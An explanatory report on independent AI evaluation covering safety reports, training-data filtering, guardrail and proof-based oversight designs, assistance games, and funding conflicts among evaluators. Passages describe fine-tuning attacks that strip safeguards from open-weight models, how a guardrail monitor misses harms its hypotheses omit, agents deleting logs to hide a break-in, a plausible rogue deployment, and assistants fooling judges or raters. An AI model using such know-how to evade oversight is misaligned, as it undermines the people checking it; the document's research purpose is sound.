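METR disclosed that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post, and that the company could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. It said that it had made no changes it considered problematic, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How a large group of experts records disagreement

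METR could publish three estimates because one team produced them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had to combine the views of over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal led the work. The writers had full control of the text but took comments from the countries' nominees, senior scientists, campaign groups and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

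Where experts disagree, the report sets out the competing positions instead of giving a vote on each finding. On jobs, for example, some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The report also describes the early evidence, which had not settled the dispute. It showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for young workers in a few occupations.

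The report gives a range for AI progress by 2030, which could slow or stop, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. It illustrates these possibilities with four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Each section also lists gaps in the evidence, so that researchers can see which studies might resolve a disagreement.

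With this method, readers can't tell how many contributors rejected a given sentence, or which ones. "Some economists" could mean three of them or half. Bengio and colleagues do acknowledge that "contributors differ on some points", and according to a disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor or government.

The report also makes confident statements that depend on their exact wording. In February 2026, it said that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* later found that a small rogue deployment had been plausible that winter, though not one that could withstand strong security. The two findings are compatible, but the second might have surprised someone who had read only the first.

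The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, which is old for AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also suggest that findings should lapse when conditions change, which would also suit a report published only once a year.

### Do caveats help companies delay?

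A company can use an evaluator's doubts as a reason not to act. If METR says that no estimate of Sol's abilities is robust, OpenAI could argue that without firm evidence of danger, it has no reason to hold the model back. A government could also wait for better data, which might arrive only after the company had replaced the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

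If a report lists twenty caveats, readers can't tell which would change the conclusion, and a company can pick the most convenient one. METR helps with this in its reviews of Anthropic by separating "significant" problems from "critical" ones. Evaluators can also state which way each uncertainty is likely to push the result. Poor elicitation, for instance, makes a model look less dangerous than it is, so a company can hardly cite it as a reason for less caution.

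Leaving the caveats out would help companies more, though. Without METR's warning, OpenAI could have quoted the 270 hours to customers and the 11.3 hours to regulators. If an evaluator hides a weakness in its evaluation, the company usually knows enough about its own model to find the weakness and publicise it. Readers would then have good reason to doubt the evaluator's better-supported findings as well.

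Uncertainty helps the company if a regulator must show that a model is dangerous before intervening, but it favours delay if the company must show that the model is safe before release. Under a rule that required 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000, a company that had run 1,000 tests without a failure would have to run another 29,000.

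## Open models and alternative designs built outside companies

Evaluators can measure how a company's model behaves, but they can rarely find out which part of its training made it behave that way. To do so, they would need to compare it with a second model trained in the same way except for one change. Researchers outside the companies can make such pairs from fully open models, whose makers publish the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. An open-weight model such as gpt-oss is less useful because researchers can train it further but can't remove anything from the training it has already had.

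To find out whether a certain kind of text makes models deceptive, a team can run the published training twice, once with that text and once without it. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between the two models comes from either the text or chance. The team can estimate the effect of chance by training more pairs. If the question is only about the last stage of training, the team can start from a saved intermediate version, called a checkpoint, and avoid most of the computation. Apollo plans to query OpenAI's checkpoints for similar reasons, but other researchers won't be able to repeat that work.

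Experiments on open models test a developer's claim only indirectly. They can show whether a safeguard works on a model whose training is public, but not whether a company applied it properly to its own model.

### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that none of these companies has explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, therefore tested filtering on its own models.

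The method matters most for models with public weights. A developer usually makes a model safer after its main training, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can undo this with a few hundred steps of further training, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would be harder to make unsafe.

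Their filter has two stages. The first checks each training document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data. The rest go to a small classifier that estimates whether the text is about the dangerous topics or only ordinary biology. The word search takes little computing power, and because it handles most documents, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms.

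The researchers then trained several models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). They trained one on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. For comparison, they also applied circuit breaking, one of the best existing safeguards, to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text.

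The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing scores 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never presents the options side by side.

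On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they scored no worse on standard tests of general knowledge. Circuit breaking did about as well, and the two methods' results differed only when the researchers attacked the models with more training.

In the main attack, the researchers trained each model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this better than any of the alternatives and withstood over ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless Wikipedia articles. The same retraining left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A company that adapts an open model for its own customers might therefore remove circuit breaking by accident.

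The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. Given the summary, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore recover much of what it had missed in training. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using supplied information, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

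O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the text could also read it without the model's help. That reduces the danger, though a model that can explain a difficult paper may still be of some use to a novice.

They also tried teaching the model false biology by training it on documents that another AI had rewritten to include errors. Anthropic had reported success with a similar technique, but here it did not convincingly improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that their own documents were part of the cause, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but it does show that the technique is harder to use in large-scale training than Anthropic's demonstration might suggest.

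The resistance to retraining is less impressive in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and anyone who can run it for a hundred steps can probably run it for many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material than computing power, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much material a determined attacker would need.

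Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for improving behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data of smaller models, and the models sometimes became easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text, but can learn a laboratory technique only from the few documents that describe it. If they are right, a developer can cite filtering as evidence that its model lacks certain knowledge, but not that the model will behave well.

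### Apertus, Marin and OLMo

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, together with the training code, the means to reconstruct the training data, and intermediate versions. The larger model has about ten times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Apertus's training data covers more than 1,000 languages, so researchers could use it to study whether a safeguard that works in English also works in languages that commercial developers seldom test.

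Marin, a project that began at Stanford, also publishes its experiments while they are running. Its researchers describe each experiment publicly before they start and keep the failures on the record. This guards against the selective reporting that makes company benchmarks hard to interpret. Marin released its first model, with 8 billion parameters, in May 2025 and a 32-billion-parameter model later that year.

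OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, is the longest-running of the three and had the most trouble in 2026. According to the website LabIndex, the first OLMo came out in February 2024. The site also lists OLMo 3, which has 32 billion parameters, and OLMo Hybrid, which came out in March 2026 and matched OLMo 3 after training on 35% fewer tokens.

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left that same month. GeekWire reported that the chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, was also leaving and that Peter Clark had become interim chief executive. Farhadi and Lebrecht both went to Microsoft, where GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 people, including the core of the OLMo team. One of them was Hanna Hajishirzi, who led OLMo. She had also led a project to build open models for science, for which the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia are providing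 $152 million, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*.

Ai2 said its programmes for 2026 were fully funded and that the science project would continue. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. But in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, a researcher who worked on the later stages of OLMo's training writes that he never got another big project of that kind going after OLMo 3.

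Microsoft can't take the existing OLMo models away, because anyone can keep a copy of the data and code. The loss will matter more over the next few years, because experiments on OLMo 3 will be less informative about commercial models as those improve, and building a successor requires people who know how to train one.

### A predictor that blocks dangerous actions

Some researchers outside the companies think testing and repairing today's kind of AI won't be enough, so they are designing other kinds. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). His non-agentic "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that checks what an AI agent is about to do.

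As a guardrail, it would consider several explanations of what is going on, estimate how probable each is given the evidence, and estimate how likely the agent's proposed action is to cause harm if that explanation is true. The overall probability of harm is the average over the explanations, weighted by their probabilities:

P(harm | action, evidence) = Σ P(explanation | evidence) × P(harm | action, explanation)

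For example, suppose an agent asks to delete old log files. The system assigns a 95% probability to this being routine tidying, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%, and a 5% probability to the agent hiding traces of a break-in, in which case the chance of harm is 60%. The overall chance of harm is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 3.1%. If the people in charge have set a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion, whereas a system that considered only the most likely explanation would allow it because 0.1% is below the threshold.

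The guardrail also has to be trustworthy. A system rewarded when its predictions come true might learn to influence events. For instance, it could cause a bank run by publishing a prediction that one will happen. In July 2026 LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, published a paper on how to prevent this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises the method. Training rewards the system for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence, never for the effects of its answers. The system also learns to treat human writing as evidence that somebody claimed something, rather than as fact or as an example to imitate. Separate code that people can inspect carries out any actions the larger system needs to take, such as searching the web.

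LawZero says its paper proves that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes the system towards that. The argument depends on those conditions, which a real neural network will satisfy approximately at best.

LawZero began in June 2025 with about $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. It has since secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Some of this will pay for its own computing centre in Canada, which LawZero says it needs to pursue its research at scale. Its main published support for the Scientist AI design is still theoretical, and it has yet to show that such a system can supervise a leading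 commercial agent.

That will be expensive. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio said at the launch that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped a demonstration of the method would persuade governments, donors or companies to pay for training at full scale. A company would then have to run a second system as capable as its product and accept a delay whenever the guardrail blocked something harmless.

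A problem probably worse than cost is that the guardrail's estimate may be far too low if the explanations it considers don't include the correct one. A stricter threshold won't necessarily help. In the example, a system whose explanations didn't include a break-in would put the risk at 0.1%. Outsiders could check its estimates for common events by seeing whether about 3% of the actions it rates at 3% risk turn out to be harmful. They couldn't do this for catastrophes that have never happened, which are the events people most want a guardrail for.

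### Mathematical proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a system is safe in every situation, which no number of successful tests can do. In 2024, the British research funding agency ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aimed to obtain such proofs for AI used in the physical world.

The original design, which the programme called a gatekeeper, has three parts. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of the system that the AI will affect. For an electricity grid, it would describe how demand, weather and power lines behave, and how uncertain each of these is. The second is a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes mathematically. It might require that the AI's plan add no more than one in a million to the chance of a blackout, compared with doing nothing. The third is a verifier, a program that checks a proof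 that the plan meets the specification in the world model. If the proof fails, the AI can't carry out the plan.

Such a proof can be easy to check, even though it may be very hard to find. One method is to give every possible state of the grid a score of zero or more. The score must be at least 1 in any state that counts as a blackout, and under the AI's plan the expected score must never rise from one step to the next. The chance of ever having a blackout is then no greater than the starting score, so a starting score of 0.001 guarantees a chance of at most 0.1%. A powerful AI can search for a suitable scoring rule, and a small, simple program can check that the rule meets these conditions, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

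This would also ease the conflict between secrecy and outside testing. A company could give a regulator a proof to check instead of asking it to rely on an attestation. In some cases, the company might be able to do this without revealing confidential details of the system.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a plan to fund teams that would train specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading companies' models had improved faster than he expected and would soon be able to do much of the work anyway. ARIA moved the plan's £18 million to its tools for writing and checking proofs. It later also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems.

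In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. Without an agreement, a gatekeeper protects only those who choose to use one. ARIA had also hoped that the most dangerous AI might never become openly available, but the plan describes that hypothesis as "falsified" by the pace of progress. The programme therefore concentrates on making software and hardware harder to attack. It is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

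These projects are still unproven, and the programme ends in late 2027. The best evidence that the approach can work comes from an older American military programme, HACMS. Its researchers used software with mathematically proven components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, on real vehicles. The components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, even on a manned helicopter. But the effort needed to prove software correct has historically grown much too fast as programs get larger, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this.

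A proof applies to the world model, and the real grid may contain a faulty switch that the model leaves out. Ammann acknowledges that as machines do more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check carefully. This checking is manageable for a firewall because engineers can state precisely which messages should get through. It is much harder for a general assistant because nobody can yet write "does not manipulate the user" as a formula. For now, safety proofs are more likely to protect the systems that an AI might attack than to show that the AI itself is safe.

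### Assistants that are unsure what people want

Companies train assistants partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which can teach an assistant to please or mislead the raters. To avoid this, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, have proposed a design called an assistance game. The human and the assistant share a goal, but only the human knows what it is. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the human does, and its score depends on how well it achieves that goal, not on the human's approval.

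An assistant that accounts for its own uncertainty has a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it is tidying a desk and assigns a 20% chance to a pile of paper being important. Throwing away rubbish gains 1 point, and throwing away important notes loses 10. Clearing the pile without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2. If asking first loses 0.1 points, its expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.1, or 0.7, so the assistant asks. The same calculation gives it a reason to let people correct it.

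Until recently, researchers had solved such games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human can see the plan of the finished house. Both score a point for each correct block they place or remove and lose one for each mistake.

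A standard trial-and-error method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own correct blocks helped a little, but the researchers warned that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more by stopping the human from building and doing the work itself.

Their new method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A search program then uses those predictions to simulate possible actions and choose between them. The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated human, which they made from recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. They added some planning ability so that the simulated human built at a realistic speed.

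They compared the result with two assistants trained more like commercial ones. One predicted what the human would do next, like software that completes a programmer's code. The other had further training in imitating an expert helper. These are the averages with the simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | — |
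| Predicts the next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers then tested AssistanceZero with real people, who built the same house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others.

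The comparison may somewhat overstate AssistanceZero's advantage. The imitating assistant learned from only a handful of sessions, whereas commercial assistants learn from enormous numbers of examples. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out the approval-based training they criticise, because it doesn't fit the game easily. So the experiment shows that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but not that they produce a more honest assistant than the companies' methods.

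The assistant also depends on its model of the human. If it misreads what people mean by their actions, it may become confident of the wrong goal and stop asking. A chatbot would need a far better model than the one in Minecraft, since people express their wishes in more complicated ways than by placing blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using one language model to play the user and another to judge whether the assistant achieved the user's goal, but the assistant might then learn to fool the judge instead of the user.

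In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a human and an assistant who play a game repeatedly. Their algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have achieved. They also proved that no practical algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in every such game, though particular games may be easier. The running time of their algorithms grows with the number of possible hidden states, so with 10^400 possible houses they would be too slow to use without some shortcut.

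### Do companies neglect this work?

Advocates of these designs often say that companies neglect them. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio told Fortune that most leading developers keep pursuing autonomous agents because they face pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. The complaint seems right when Scientist AI is meant to replace agents, since companies make money from AI that does things for their customers.

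Companies are also developing many of the components of these designs. Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek have both built systems that find formal mathematical proofs, and ARIA cancelled its own training plans because it expected commercial models to become good enough. Companies have an interest in building such systems because customers will pay for code that can be shown to work. Several developers also filter their training data, though they don't say how. Nvidia helps pay for open models at Ai2, and the cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips that EleutherAI used to develop its filters.

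In February 2026, OpenAI also promised $7.5 million, a small sum for the company, to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The fund gives most projects between £50,000 and £1 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". The company also wanted to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. These statements come fairly close to admitting that companies don't pursue some important ideas.

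Companies mostly neglect to publish enough for others to check their results. A developer can run the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on a much larger model than EleutherAI can, but if it reports only that it "filtered harmful content", nobody else learns whether the filter worked.

### From small models to large ones

The *Deep Ignorance* models were weak even for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology test, so there was little dangerous knowledge for the filter to keep out. Leading commercial models are far larger and are trained with much more computing power.

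Some evidence suggests that the result holds across model sizes. An earlier team had made small models ignorant of chosen subjects in a similar way, with at most 500 million parameters and 500 steps of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues got a similar result with a model about 14 times as large and 20 times as many steps. But the two teams used different methods, and both worked with models much smaller than commercial ones. A larger model might work out the missing facts from related science that the filter let through, or relearn them from fewer examples. It would almost certainly make better use of documents an attacker supplied, so the weakness the researchers found may get worse with size.

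Failures on small models may carry over to large ones better than successes do. If a few hours of retraining remove a safeguard from a small model, a developer who claims that the same safeguard will hold on a large open-weight model should have to show it. A success on a small model suggests only that the method is worth trying on a larger one. The Minecraft experiment illustrates the risk of concluding more, because an assistant trained with the standard method could easily build a house when it knew the plan but was almost useless when it had to guess the plan.

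Researchers can learn more by repeating an experiment at several model sizes and seeing whether the effect grows or shrinks. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this for filtering. Outsiders could use Apertus and OLMo to study some questions on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but for larger models they need the companies' help. Developers routinely train a series of smaller models to plan a large one, so the companies could train each with and without the filter and publish the difference.

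## Who pays the evaluators

The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips for EleutherAI's filters, and OpenAI gave money to a British fund for alignment research. Such gifts let outsiders do work they couldn't otherwise afford. But funders may influence which questions researchers ask, how they word the results, and whether they publish them. Evaluators also get non-cash help, such as free use of the models they test.

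### Fees from the company under test

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the energy company Enron as a warning. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company, and ignored signs of fraud. If Andersen upset Enron, it risked losing the consulting work as well as the audit, so it had more to lose than a firm that only did the audit.

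Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty raises both problems. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, it could lose Anthropic's money and cast doubt on a tool Accenture relies on. Faculty could avoid this without hiding the fault, by describing it as "moderate" or by spending the next month on a question less likely to embarrass anyone.

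Anthropic more or less concedes that developers paying their own evaluators is a problem. It said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

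In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says evaluators should charge for their work, as assessors in established industries do. It generally asks for a fair market price, but refuses fees that depend on the result and other grants or investments from companies it tests or expects to test. Employees with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation. These rules protect the current evaluation reasonably well, but an evaluator may still soften a report because it hopes for another contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?"

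### OpenAI and FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't say that OpenAI had paid for it. The next month OpenAI announced its model o3, which scored just over 25% on problems where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only around that time.

A contractor for Epoch complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Epoch should have disclosed OpenAI's funding earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post said the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the FrontierMath problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Most had believed only Epoch would use their work.

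Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the questions and all the answers except the answers to a set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. This restriction presumably made it harder for outsiders to find the errors that Epoch corrected in 2026.

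Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The public didn't know about OpenAI's role because of this restriction, but Epoch says the contract did allow it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and it told only some of them.

Epoch admitted that it should have been more systematic and transparent, and its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish the same information. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its larger paid engagements, including further work for OpenAI, which paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026.

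The dispute showed that OpenAI had an interest in a high score and an opportunity to tune its model to the answers, but not that it did so. Better evidence of tuning would be a model scoring higher on the problems whose answers OpenAI had than on the 50 whose answers it lacked. OpenAI's funding also didn't show that Epoch favoured the company. In Epoch's own test, o3-mini got only about a third of the score OpenAI had reported, though critics were watching Epoch closely by then.

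Researchers sometimes publish results that embarrass whoever pays them. Gebru, for example, worked at Microsoft Research when she co-wrote *Gender Shades*. But single cases can't show how often money affects results. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing which found that financial incentives systematically bias auditors towards findings that suit management. To look for the same pattern in AI, researchers would have to compare many paid and unpaid evaluations of similar claims, and there are probably too few so far.

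### Free access to models

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and took none from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. It does accept "significant free tokens", which let it run companies' models without paying. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have supplied access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

This dependence may affect which models METR tests. On the same page, METR marks nearly all of its evaluations since 2023 as partnerships. The only three it marks "no company involvement" covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR didn't need those developers' cooperation because anyone can download the models' weights.

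METR could use its donations to pay for ordinary access like any other customer. But a company decides who may test an unreleased model or one without its safeguards, so METR would still depend on the company's goodwill even if it paid for all its usage. METR relies mainly on disclosure to guard against conflicts of interest. It promises to reduce them where it can and to disclose any remaining ones in its reports on companies.

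### Donations

METR gets nearly all its money from donors. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, which collects money from philanthropists, raised about $38 million for a project involving METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million more in commitments from the previous six months.

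CNBC compares the $71 million with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported for 2024. The comparison is rough because donors may spread a commitment over several years. The Audacious grant alone was larger than METR's contributions for the year METR announced it. Still, METR clearly has much more money than it did.

Donors probably have the most influence over which questions evaluators study. The Audacious money was for tests of dangerous capabilities, and a donor who fears a catastrophe is unlikely to pay for a study of biased hiring software. An evaluator might also hesitate to report that its donors' main worry was exaggerated. Having many donors helps, because the evaluator can afford to lose one. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and people at the trading firm Jane Street. Epoch relies much more on a single donor. According to Epoch's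 own list of donations, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has given it about $48 million since 2022, more than nine-tenths of the total value of the donations with stated amounts.

METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies, according to its *Why donate?*. But in an earlier appeal for money, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

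The stricter rule doesn't cover people who own part of a company without working there. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately relied on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Bass said that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic helped fund Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures, which supported METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. It cited a Forbes estimate that the holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion.

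Bass's argument has weak points. Moskovitz says that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gains nothing personally. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, says the shares didn't go to his organisation. METR doesn't name either grantmaker among its supporters, although its list is incomplete and includes pooled funds that have their own donors. Even if Bass were right about every step, he would have shown only that a donor to METR might have more to give away when Anthropic does well. That is a reason for disclosure, but poor evidence that METR has changed a finding. METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing how much each large donor gives, as Epoch does.

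### Government money

METR also gets support from the UK AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Governments have less reason than a company to protect a particular product, but they may prefer questions about national security or want to avoid a report that annoys a company they hope will invest in the country.

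Clients can also affect what evaluators publish. Epoch, which has advised the British government and the European AI Office, considers whether the work will be public and whether Epoch will have full editorial control over what it publishes when choosing clients. It sometimes accepts work that won't be public, such as advising governments on sensitive subjects. An evaluator can limit the problem by agreeing in advance which findings will stay secret, and by keeping enough other income to refuse bad terms.

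### Industry grants to researchers

A company that gives research grants can influence a field without interfering in any study. *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* (Tarantola) describes Anthropic's 2024 offer to pay outsiders to build new tests. The company named the subjects it wanted, including hacking, weapons, misalignment and social manipulation. These were sensible choices, but a university group that wanted to check whether Anthropic kept its privacy promises would have needed other funding.

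University researchers are exposed to pressure from funders because a professor may need several years of funding for each doctoral student. If companies offer grants in a few subjects, academics have a reason to move towards those subjects. They may also avoid annoying a company that could renew a grant, even if the grant has no conditions.

Evaluators are more independent of their funders if another body chooses the projects, as with OpenAI's gift to the British fund, or controls the study. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the funders didn't control the design, but one of them had a seat on the board that authorised publication. A university can avoid that by keeping funders off any such board.

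### Evaluators with something else to sell

Chatbot Arena began as a university project and is now a company, LMArena. Academics need other academics to trust their papers, but LMArena now needs customers, and the most obvious customers for a ranking of AI models are the developers it ranks. They would presumably pay to learn how an unreleased model would rank. This makes the dispute over private testing more serious. The limits Singh and colleagues want on private variants would also limit a service LMArena could sell, and publishing every score would make that service less attractive.

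Apollo's plan to sell monitoring tools creates a similar conflict. Its published rules bar grants and investments from companies it tests but don't mention product sales. Epoch holds semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. It says the gains would let it do more when its work matters most, but the shares also give it a stake in the industry's success.

An evaluator's interests can change quickly, as Hugging Face's did. Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026) reports that the company turned down $500 million from the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025, and that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was still reluctant to have a single dominant investor in June 2026. On 3 September he agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia for $12.93 billion. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was in early discussions with Hugging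 Face about evaluation.

In this case, the evaluator might be too harsh. Nvidia builds its own open models and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, report claims*, wants open models to remain competitive with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. A damaging report on Claude could help Nvidia, but it could also hurt Nvidia if Anthropic then bought fewer chips. The direction of any bias is therefore hard to predict.

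In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that its users won't need Nvidia's chips. These promises protect users, but they wouldn't make a Hugging Face review of Anthropic independent. Hugging Face would at least need a rule that nobody at Nvidia could see or change the review before publication.

### Shared staff and outlook

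Even an evaluator with no financial conflict of interest may think too much like the developers it evaluates. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its main donors have links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

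METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

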